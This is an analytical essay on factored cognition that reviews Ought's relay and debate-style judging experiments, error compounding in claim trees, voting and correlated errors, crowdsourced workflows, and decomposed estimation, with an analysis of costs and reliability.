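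The two accounts agree that the documents were messy and that players lost time reading them. They disagree about whether progress accumulated. The organisers have better evidence on this, because they published the successive states of the notes and code. In Prize Strings and Empty Chairs, players clearly built on earlier work. The sceptic's account is second-hand, and he remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he said he wasn't sure.

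The lone-solver explanation is harder to dismiss. It fits the wide variation in skill, and one researcher who was fairly hopeful about factored cognition predicted something similar before anyone played. He thought that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth player might well ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave later players to write the program. He expected a much harder puzzle to take more than fifty times as long when split up. If the explanation is true of even two of the four solved problems, Relay's record as a test of shared work is worse than it looks. We can't tell from the number of solved problems alone, because a correct answer counts the same whether one person or forty contributed to it.

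### Where the extra time goes

The time that people lose by splitting a problem goes into reading in, writing for strangers, repeating work and waiting. Waiting lengthens the time on the clock but adds no working time. The effect of the other costs depends heavily on the size of the pieces, as a simple model shows. Suppose a turn lasts L minutes, of which a player spends r minutes reading in and w minutes writing notes for the next player. If a share d of what remains repeats something that somebody has already done, then

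overhead = L / ((L − r − w) × (1 − d)).

With invented values of r = 5 minutes for reading, w = 2 minutes for writing and no repetition, a ten-minute turn gives an overhead of 10/3, or about 3.3. If half of the remaining work is repetition, the overhead doubles to 6.7. With 30-minute turns and the same reading and writing times, the overheads are 30/23 ≈ 1.3 without repetition and 2.6 with it. The model counts every useful minute as equal to a minute of solo work, which favors the relay, and it ignores the lone worker's own reading. But it shows why an overhead measured for one size of piece cannot hold for every size. It also shows what happened to the player with the ten-page document. When reading time r reaches the turn length L, he has no time left to work, and adding more people only makes the document longer.

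#### Reading in

Professional programmers have the same trouble with unfamiliar work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that contractors working on five issues in an unfamiliar software project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A maintainer remembers similar bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick fix or a thorough one. None of that is in the task description. Skill may explain part of the gap. A contractor who stayed for a year would overcome much of the disadvantage, whereas a Relay player started almost from nothing every time.

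People take time to resume even their own work. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers and measured the time to the first edit after a break. Only 10 per cent of sessions had an edit within a minute, and in about 30 per cent it took more than half an hour. When programmers looked at other parts of the code first, 16 per cent began editing within a minute, another 25 per cent within five minutes and another 22 per cent within fifteen. The remaining 37 per cent had still changed nothing after fifteen minutes, by which time a ten-minute Relay turn would have ended. Some of them were probably doing useful work such as debugging, and none had a ten-minute deadline. But they already knew the programs and didn't have to make sense of a stranger's notes.

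#### Writing for strangers

Someone who works alone can leave most of her reasoning unwritten. A Relay player has to write down what she tried, why it failed and what to do next, and a Mosaic player has to fit everything that matters into a short question. Splitting a task can make it take longer even when nobody hands work to another person. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) had people do simple tasks both whole and in ready-made pieces. Adding up a receipt took about 42 seconds longer in pieces because people had to enter a running total for every item, but transcribing speech took no longer. When a person splits problems for an AI, the AI can do much of the background reading in seconds, but she still has to write down what it needs to know. Larger pieces reduce this writing because they require fewer questions.

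#### Repeating work

People who can't see each other's work don't know what has already been done, so it's hard for them to avoid repeating it. Relay's shared document should have prevented this, but it only helped if players had time to read it. Players also had reason to check the code they were given. Ought noted that players who don't know each other can't be confident that earlier players haven't introduced bugs, and sometimes earlier players had. Tests reduce the time spent checking, since a player who runs a reliable test doesn't need to reread the code it covers.

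#### Waiting

When several people have to contribute, each may be ready at a different time. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, compared software changes made at a single site with changes that involved people at two or more sites. In one department, the average change took about 5 days at a single site and 12.7 days across sites. In another department, with a different product, the figures were 7 and 18 days, so changes across sites took about 2.5 times as long in both. The changes that crossed sites involved more people, and the number of people was strongly related to how long a change took. These figures measure calendar time, not hours worked. In a survey of the first department, people reported about as many delays caused by colleagues at their own site as by colleagues elsewhere, but the average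 delay was 0.9 days for the former and 2.4 days for the latter.

The longest delay in Ought's own work seems to have been in a tree from 2019 that was still unfinished after more than two months. It was part of the experiments in which a judge questioned two experts about a music review. Ought reports that the tree had 42 subquestions and that 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. Including the root, there were 43 questions, with an average of about 4.5 assignments each. Two experts and a judge account for three assignments per question, or 129 in all. Many of the other 66 were presumably judges returning to a question after one of its subquestions had been answered.

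The 22 participants completed 195 assignments in 61 days, an average of about 9 each, or one a week. Ought does not give the length of an assignment, so we can't calculate the overhead. But even if each took a full hour and no two overlapped, somebody was working on the tree for only 195 of the 1,464 hours, or 13 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, work on the tree was on hold until someone became available. Some of that time was nights and weekends, and participants may have given the tree low priority because nobody needed it quickly.

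More participants would shorten the wait, but isolation limits how much each can do, because someone who has worked on one branch may know too much to work on another. One admirer of Ought's experiments built a model to estimate how many users it would take to answer a root question within three hours at any time of day, and got a range of 600 to 36,000 from inputs he called sloppy. AI solvers would remove most of this delay, since they are available at any hour and can start each piece without memory of the others. The remaining delay would come mainly from waiting for a person to write the next subquestion.

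## How errors in the pieces and in the splitting add up

Splitting a question gives more people the chance to get something wrong. A judge can believe a false answer or reject a true one, and whoever wrote the subquestions may have left out the one that mattered. Most of what we know about how often people make these errors comes from two of Ought's factored evaluation experiments.

### The game with a malicious expert

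In the 2019 game about music reviews, the judge could read only 650 characters, so she depended on two experts, one honest and one malicious. Ought let the malicious expert lie about anything except quotes and their position in the review, so a dispute could always end at a line of text that both experts had to accept. Each question the judge asked started a new game, in which a different judge saw only that question and the experts' two answers.

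Ought illustrates this with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert claims it could have worked and the other denies it. The judge, who has never heard of the project, asks for the best argument for the first answer, and then asks how strong that argument is. The second question goes to a new judge, who can ask something narrower, and so on until a judge can choose between two answers without asking further questions. If that last judge picks the wrong answer, the judge above her receives a lie that looks like an established fact. The higher judge will only notice if it conflicts with the answers to her few other questions.

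Good ways of questioning the experts had to be devised. Ought lists two strategies besides those described earlier, in which the judge asks for a procedure or the experts set out complete arguments in advance. In one, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims, and the experts provide evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In the other, by Liam Donovan, the experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead. All four strategies rely on the experts to show the judge where to look, but the malicious expert gives advice too, so the judge still has to tell good advice from bad.

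By late 2019 Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It decided to have its own employees devise the strategies and test them on much smaller trees. It also decided to give each step to several people, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and one such mistake could let a malicious expert win.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

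*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues at Ought, reports the next experiment, which removed the questioning and gave judges breakdowns that other people had already written. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotes that supported them. Another expert added rebuttals, which could only be further quotes from the review.

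Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotes. These depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and Ought showed judges each step without the others. One judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true after reading its quotes, while another estimated how likely the root claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were.

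Ought combined these estimates by a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates exceeded a chosen threshold. A low percentile leaves the decision to the most sceptical judges. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, and the step passes only if the threshold is lower than that.

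The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Ought collected 826 of the judgments at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

### What the judges got right

At depth 0, where the judges saw no argument, they could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims. Any success at the other depths must therefore come from the arguments.

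Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct). It considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one, so for each depth it chose the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
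|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the judges were right about 34 of the 49 claims. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right about 25.

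The second layer of splitting made almost no difference. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, but this took 4.5 times as many judgments (1,552 versus 344). Some depth-2 judges also saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotes. Ought acknowledges that the results do not show whether the two depths differ. This is a serious gap, since factored cognition only works on hard problems if adding layers helps.

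Even the headline figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals (by Wilson's method) are about 62 to 98 per cent for the precision of 10 out of 11 and about 24 to 61 per cent for the recall of 10 out of 24. Ought also chose its settings after seeing the data, which these intervals don't account for. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall rises to 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision is 0.60, accuracy 0.55 and recall 0.25. Only a few combinations of settings worked well, so the ones Ought chose would probably do worse on new trees.

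The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most claims, including most of those that an expert had written to be false. Very low estimates were more informative. Nine false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25 per cent, compared with one true claim. If Ought had rejected only these ten claims, it would still have accepted the other 16 false claims along with 23 true ones, a precision of 23/39, or 0.59.

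Ought lists several other weaknesses. The expert who wrote a claim also built its tree, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. These experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. The claims all stayed close to the text, so the results provide little evidence about longer chains of inference. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from anyone who reported knowing too much. Ought also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment and did not control how many people judged each step. The experts may have been worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the judges look better than they were.

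### Who made the mistakes

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought examined the misjudged trees one by one. It used the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold for this, so the errors are not the ones in the table above. There were 12 false negatives, meaning true claims that the judges rejected, and 9 false positives, meaning false claims that they accepted. (The published precision of 0.60 at this setting fits eight false positives better than nine.)

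Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of the 12 false negatives. Some experts wrote ambiguous claims, some didn't give clear enough evidence, and some made subclaims too specific for the quotes to support. In three of the other four trees, the evidence was indirect or it was debatable whether the root claim was true. Ought does not list judges misreading good steps among the common causes of false negatives.

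Eight of the nine false-positive trees contained steps that were too complex, and in eight of the nine the judges overlooked that an important piece of evidence was missing. Seven trees had both problems. These errors are harder to attribute to either the expert or the judge. An expert arguing for a false claim is supposed to make it convincing, so she does her job well if she hides a large leap in one step, and the judge who misses it makes the mistake. But the leap might have been easier to see if the steps had been smaller.

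One of these trees concerned a film that China had banned. In simplified form, its root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the whole world despite the ban. The expert supported this with four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
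3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judge of the top step had to assume that all four subclaims were true, and they do seem to add up to the root claim. But the fourth is only that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film. He was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and the four subclaims don't rule that out. The tree needed one more question, about which aspect of the film he was glad to see spread. The second expert could not point out this gap, because a rebuttal had to be a quote and no line in the review said that a subclaim was missing.

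The fault was in how the leaves fitted together, so checking each one more carefully would not have helped. A person who splits a problem for an AI can make the same mistake even if every leaf is certified correct.

Her position is most like an expert's when building a tree for a true claim, because both want the work to succeed. If that comparison holds, bad splitting is a common reason good work fails. But the evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only 12 trees and Ought's own staff decided what had gone wrong in each.

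### Context that does not fit in a quote

Some trees failed because the judges needed more context than 200 characters can hold. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were in their twenties, partly because one had graduated from college.

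In cases like this, according to Ought, the probability of the claim is above 0.6 given only the quote, but below 0.1 given the quote and the whole text. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough to correct the impression. In other cases the relevant remarks were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a 200-character quote covers 4 per cent of that.

True claims had this problem too. In one review, a paragraph praises a film by describing what happens to its heroine, Ruth, who puts up with an old racist at work and then meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence in it.

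Ought expected larger trees to help with both problems, and it wanted to let experts write rebuttals as claims with their own quotes. This would probably work for the activists, since an expert could point out that one of them is a college graduate and quote the line. It is less promising for Ruth, because someone would have to summarise the effect of the whole paragraph, and a judge who had not read it would have to trust the summary.

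How well language models judge claims also depends on what the splitter puts next to each piece. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, used 399 rumours about breaking news, which a language model had split into 1,169 subclaims. Human annotators marked the evidence for each subclaim. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the rumours. It scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it read them whole. The score rose to 0.63 when the model had correct verdicts on the subclaims and saw only the relevant evidence beside each one. With the same evidence but the model's own verdicts, the score was 0.60. It fell to 0.43, much lower than without splitting, when the model's own verdicts were used and all the evidence appeared beside every subclaim.

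*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting did not help a stronger model either. GPT-4 checked two to four pieces of each claim against documents and accepted the claim only if it accepted every piece, the same weakest-link rule that Ought used. Its accuracy hardly changed, although the work cost two to four times as much.

Splitting can be quite accurate when it takes little judgment. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 passages that an AI had split into separate claims. They found faults in 11, or 9 per cent, most of them minor, such as a slight shift in meaning. None of the splits left anything out, and correcting the faults barely changed the scores. But this kind of splitting only separates statements that are already on the page, so it could not have supplied the missing question about the Chinese film, which was not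 written anywhere.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a true claim has n steps, each step passes with probability r, and the steps are independent. Under the weakest-link rule,

recall = rⁿ.

With Ought's recall of 0.42 and an average of 4.2 steps, r = 0.42^(1/4.2), or about 0.81. A tree with 50 such steps would almost never pass, since 0.81⁵⁰ is about 1 in 38,000. To accept 90 per cent of true claims with 50 steps, r would have to be 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.998, so a step could wrongly fail only about once in 500.

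Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually be reliable. If each claim had 3.2 subclaims, as at depth 2, a depth-5 tree would have 1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ steps, or about 152. For a recall of 90 per cent, r would then have to be about 0.9993.

Splitting is supposed to make up for this by making each step easier, so that r rises as n grows. Ought's data give a hint of this effect. At depth 1, a true claim had to pass only one step and did so 36 per cent of the time. A tree with 4.2 steps would match that rate if each step passed with probability 0.36^(1/4.2), or 0.78, and the implied figure was 0.81. This suggests that the smaller steps were easier, but only by about enough to offset their greater number. The comparison is rough because Ought used different settings at the two depths.

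False claims benefit from long trees in a misleading way. Suppose one step of a false claim's tree is bad, and judges miss it with probability m. The claim gets through only if they also pass all the sound steps, so

false acceptance rate = m × rⁿ⁻¹.

At n = 4.2 and r = 0.81, the second factor is 0.81^3.2, or about 0.51. Even if judges never noticed a bad step, they would stop about half of the false claims by wrongly rejecting a sound one. A good record of rejecting false claims therefore doesn't prove that judges can find the flaw.

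In Ought's game Most Interesting Branch, the two experts agreed to explore only one path down the tree, so far fewer judgments all have to be right. A path through a tree of depth 5 has five judgments instead of 152, and 90 per cent reliability requires each to be right with a probability of 0.9^(1/5), or 0.979. But a malicious expert will steer towards the judgment that is most likely to go wrong, so the path is not a random sample. Some arguments are also too tangled for an honest expert to find the flaw.

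### When errors are not independent

The formula is only a baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent may recover from a mistake and still succeed, and that dependence between errors can make the true figure higher or lower.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on chains of up to 20 connected tasks in simulated business software. On the longest chains, the models succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate tasks would predict. Successful runs made a median of only 14 calls to the software, so they evidently did not have to do all 20 tasks in full, which may explain part of the gap.

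*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 59.8 per cent on medium ones, then levelled off at 50.5 per cent on long tasks and 52.1 per cent on very long ones. For most of the models, the drop from short to medium tasks was larger than independent errors would produce. A likely reason is that an agent that forms a wrong idea early tends to stick with it. A mistake in the root question of a tree has a similar effect, because every question below inherits it.

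Differences in difficulty could explain such levelling off, because the hard cases fail early and leave the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether this is the cause or whether the risk of failure really falls as the work goes on. Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

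Errors may also be concentrated in some claim trees. Suppose that judges pass every step in the 42 per cent of true trees where the evidence is clear, and wrongly reject at least one step in each of the others. Recall would be 0.42 with four steps and might still be 0.42 with 50. Ought's figures are compatible with this and with an r of 0.81 at every step in every tree. Better judges would help in one case and better trees in the other.

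The rule for combining steps also matters, because under the weakest-link rule nothing can make up for one wrong rejection. If an expert built three separate arguments for a claim and only one had to succeed, recall would be 1 − 0.58³, or about 80 per cent, assuming independent errors. But false claims would also get three chances, so their acceptance rate would rise from 4 per cent to 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 per cent.

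### What more judges can repair

Asking several people the same question, which Ought calls ensembling, works well against occasional slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, collect answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead. If a single vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote as a whole is right with probability

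1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9, a single judge per step would complete 50 steps without an error only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent, of the time. If judges vote on each step until one answer leads by three votes, each step is right with probability 1/(1 + (1/9)³), or 0.9986, and all 50 are right 93 per cent of the time. This takes fewer than four votes per step on average.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. A small language model made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake. The researchers gave every model call the strategy and the current position and asked for only one move, so the model didn't have to break down the puzzle itself. The result shows how far voting can go in correcting mistakes in the pieces, but it doesn't measure mistakes in the splitting.

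Voting only works if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If 40 per cent of judges see the flaw in a step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct verdict from 40 to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2 per cent. Ought's judges tended to believe false claims, so fewer than half may often have seen the flaw. That helps to explain why the best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, almost the lowest estimate anybody gave.

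Under such a rule, adding judges makes it harder for a true claim to pass. Each tree had about 32 judgments (1,552/49), and nearly any one of them could cause a true claim to be rejected. If the judgments were independent, a recall of 0.42 would imply that each passed a true claim with probability 0.42^(1/32), or about 0.973. A true claim would then pass a step with four judges 90 per cent of the time, and a step with ten judges only 76 per cent of the time.

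Errors that the judges share also limit how much adding judges helps. Under the standard formula, N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to no more than ten independent voters, however large N is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to AI models.

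The correlation can be far higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 models to estimation questions like Ought's question about the frog. For a typical model, about 91 per cent of the variation in error came from mistakes shared by all its answers to a question. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers. Averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent. Letting the models discuss their answers cut their disagreement by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged.

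Using different models does not necessarily prevent shared errors. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. It is unclear how strongly human judges' errors correlate. Ought's judges disagreed a great deal, which suggests that they shared fewer mistakes than the models, but they shared a tendency to believe what they read.

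Every judge of a step reads the same subclaims, so a fault in the breakdown affects all of their judgments. Ten more judges of the Chinese film tree would have read the same four subclaims. A few might have noticed the leap, but the majority would have outvoted them. To average out mistakes in splitting, several people would have to break down the question independently, and somebody would have to choose between the results. Meyerson and colleagues tried something similar with AI in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, where models proposed several breakdowns and other models voted on them. Voting on breakdowns is easier in arithmetic than in most subjects. Two good breakdowns of a film review may have no subquestion in common, so the voters would need to understand both before they could say which was better.

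## Whether practice, expertise and supervision make people better at splitting

Ought's participants were new to an unusual kind of work, so their trouble with splitting may reflect only inexperience. Ought did not compare them with people who had trained for months, but three other fields have relevant evidence. Designers of crowdsourcing systems have spent years dividing jobs among strangers. Psychologists have tested whether people estimate a quantity better when they break it into parts, and cognitive scientists have studied which intermediate goals people choose.

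### Crowds that plan their own work

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small tasks for anyone to do. In early 2010 the most common payment was three cents. Large jobs must be split before they are posted, and employers normally do this themselves. Turkomatic, a system that Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, has the workers do the splitting. A worker sees a task and its price. She solves the task if the price is enough for the work, and otherwise divides it into smaller tasks, which go through the same loop with other workers. Further workers combine the results. This price-divide-solve loop produces trees much like Ought's, but the work on each task is limited by its price instead of by 90 seconds.

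In Kulkarni and colleagues' two evaluations of Turkomatic, crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the requester, the person who wanted the job done, could watch the plan grow, change tasks and answers, and ask for new ones. Her advantage probably came less from practice than from knowing what she wanted and being able to follow the whole plan, whereas a worker joined it at one point for a small payment. The result is encouraging for a person who splits problems for an AI, because she is her own requester. But the time she spends correcting a plan lowers throughput, and the improvement in quality doesn't show how much time the corrections take.

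Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave crowds more structure. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one of its headings, and others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. They made five articles this way, which each took an average of 36 tasks and cost an average of $3.26. Eight workers each wrote an article alone and were paid $3.05. Raters gave the group articles an average of 4.01 out of 5, the solo articles 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. The solo articles were 40 per cent shorter (393 words against 658), so part of the difference may be due to effort. The comparison kept pay roughly equal but not working time, so it doesn't measure overhead.

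One of the five articles had a bad outline, which damaged everything built on it. The researchers then tested whether merging outlines would help. Twenty workers each outlined an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A different worker then merged each of 20 sets of three outlines, adding nothing new. Raters preferred the merged outline to an original in 61 per cent of comparisons. Seven of the originals won 35 per cent or fewer of their comparisons, but no merged outline did that badly.

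So people can repair a bad breakdown without voting on the answers to its parts. This takes three outlines and a merge instead of one outline. The added cost is negligible when outlines are a few cents each, but three breakdowns at Ann's two hours each would take six hours before anyone merged them. Merging also can't add a heading that nobody thought of. If half of all people would include a crucial heading, the chance that at least one of three independent outlines has it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If only one person in 20 would include it, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

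### Workflows that experts design in advance

The same researchers worked with two professional journalists to have a crowd write a popular account of a scientific paper on how social influence affects which songs become popular. Their breakdown had 31 subtasks, which took 262 judgments by workers and cost about $100. Even with this expertise, they had to revise one subtask several times. It gave workers the paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, which was too much for them. It helped to give them the abstract instead, along with a finished example based on another paper.

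Four raters scored 16 opening paragraphs on a scale of 1 to 7, and the averages ranged from 1.25 to 6.25. None of the openings mentioned that it was highly unpredictable which songs would succeed, a finding the paper's first author considered important and a careful breakdown did not bring out. He added that many professional reporters had missed it too, and one of the journalists suspected that lay readers cared about other things.

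*Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to build a taxonomy without any worker needing to see the whole collection, even though choosing categories seems to require reading every item. Workers suggest categories for single items, such as travel tips, and others vote for the best suggestions. Others then decide, one item at a time, which of the surviving categories fit. A program removes tiny and duplicate categories and places one category inside another if they share enough items. Each task takes about 20 seconds.

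Chilton and her co-authors needed several attempts to find this breakdown. They first had each worker improve a shared taxonomy, but once it reached 50 categories, people could hardly read it in the time available and didn't know what to do next. Relay players had the same trouble with long shared documents. The researchers then asked workers which categories were related, and the answers were very inconsistent. Some thought "air travel" was the same as "flying", and others thought it was broader. Finally, they asked workers to name categories that covered at least two of about eight items, and got useless ones such as "good tips". Each design looks reasonable, and the researchers discovered its flaws only by trying it.

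Chilton and colleagues tested the finished Cascade workflow on three collections of 22, 67 and 100 tips, and paid four professional information architects to organise the same tips. On average, 50 per cent of Cascade's categories were also named by at least one expert, only slightly below the 55 per cent of an expert's categories that were also named by at least one other expert. The researchers put Cascade's quality at 80 to 90 per cent of the experts'.

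| Collection | Cascade categories that an expert also named | Expert categories that another expert also named |
|---|---|---|
| Editing your own writing (22 tips) | 47% | 32% |
| Side projects (67 tips) | 50% | 70% |
| Travel (100 tips) | 53% | 64% |

That estimate is somewhat generous. Cascade was compared with four experts, while each expert was compared with only three. The average also depends heavily on the smallest collection, where the experts hardly agreed with each other. On the two larger collections, Cascade reached (50 + 53) / (70 + 64), or 77 per cent, of the experts' agreement. Its taxonomies had 18.5 structural errors per 100 categories. For example, the program put "relaxation" under "motivation". The researchers suggested having people check the finished taxonomy for obvious mistakes, which would again involve someone who sees the whole taxonomy.

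The time figures are more impressive. Crowd workers spent about 43 hours on the three collections and the average expert just under 7, a 6.3-fold overhead. For nearly every step, five people did the same work, so without repetition the overhead would be about 1.3 (6.3/5). Even 6.3 is near the bottom of the range for Mosaic. A good breakdown evidently removes much of the extra time that splitting takes. But the 43 hours exclude the time spent designing Cascade and its three failed versions, and Cascade can only build taxonomies.

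Designers can pass on some of what they learn. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to collect tactics for language models, such as asking for the same thing several times to get varied ideas. A beginner with such a catalogue can avoid some of the mistakes earlier designers made, but still has to recognise which tactic suits the problem.

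### Work that changes while people do it

Every taxonomy has roughly the same shape, so a workflow that suits travel tips also suits advice on writing. Building a website or doing engineering is different, because people learn what the work requires by doing it. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hoped to manage such projects by giving paid experts a sequence of linked tasks and handovers (*Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*). Three of them later became much more sceptical. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018), Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein followed 22 workers in six teams building web applications. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when the work required it. If all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, a better fixed plan will not solve the problem.

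The workers in those teams were skilled, so inexperience can't explain the result. The problem was that the plan was written before anyone knew enough to write it. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021), a page of study notes, lists proposed remedies. Workers could press a panic button when a task no longer made sense, or return a task to an earlier stage. Project managers could handle these requests, and everyone could learn how the whole workflow fits together. These remedies all let people look beyond their own piece, which factored cognition is designed to prevent.

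Familiarity among teammates may also help. *Huddler* (Salehi, McCabe and colleagues, 2016) calls it a fundamental condition for effective teams, and Ought's relay players were strangers to each other. A person working with an AI avoids part of this problem because she stays with the project and can change her breakdown whenever a leaf returns an unexpected result. But she has to understand that result before each change, so a complex problem needs her attention throughout.

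### Estimating in parts

In crowdsourcing studies, the quality of a breakdown is hard to separate from the effort of the workers. Estimation experiments separate the two better, because the answer is a number and the experimenter can give some people the whole question and others the same question in parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people make 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some people estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several components, chosen by the researchers, that multiply to give the answer. An error ratio of 2 means that an estimate was twice or half the true value. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each quantity.

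| Quantity | Estimated whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the United States | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
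| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Splitting reduced the error ratio to about a fifth for the first six quantities, which are in the millions or billions, but roughly doubled it for the last four, which are about 4,000 or less. Dividing each whole-question error by the error after splitting and taking the geometric mean gives 4.7 for the large quantities and 0.51 for the small ones.

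Splitting fails when the parts are no easier than the whole. People disagreed as much about each part of the immigration question as about the answer, so splitting it replaced one wild guess with several. Errors in the same direction then multiply. If two factors are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, splitting reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five easier ones. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), which had 151 participants, splitting reduced the ratio from 18.0 to 5.7 for the three hardest quantities.

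Even where splitting helps, it mainly prevents enormous errors. Across MacGregor and Armstrong's ten problems, split estimates were no more likely than direct ones to come within 10 per cent of the truth (9.0 per cent did, compared with 10.9 per cent of direct estimates). Reducing an error from a factor of 90 to a factor of two greatly improves an estimate for a business plan, but a mathematical lemma has to be exactly right.

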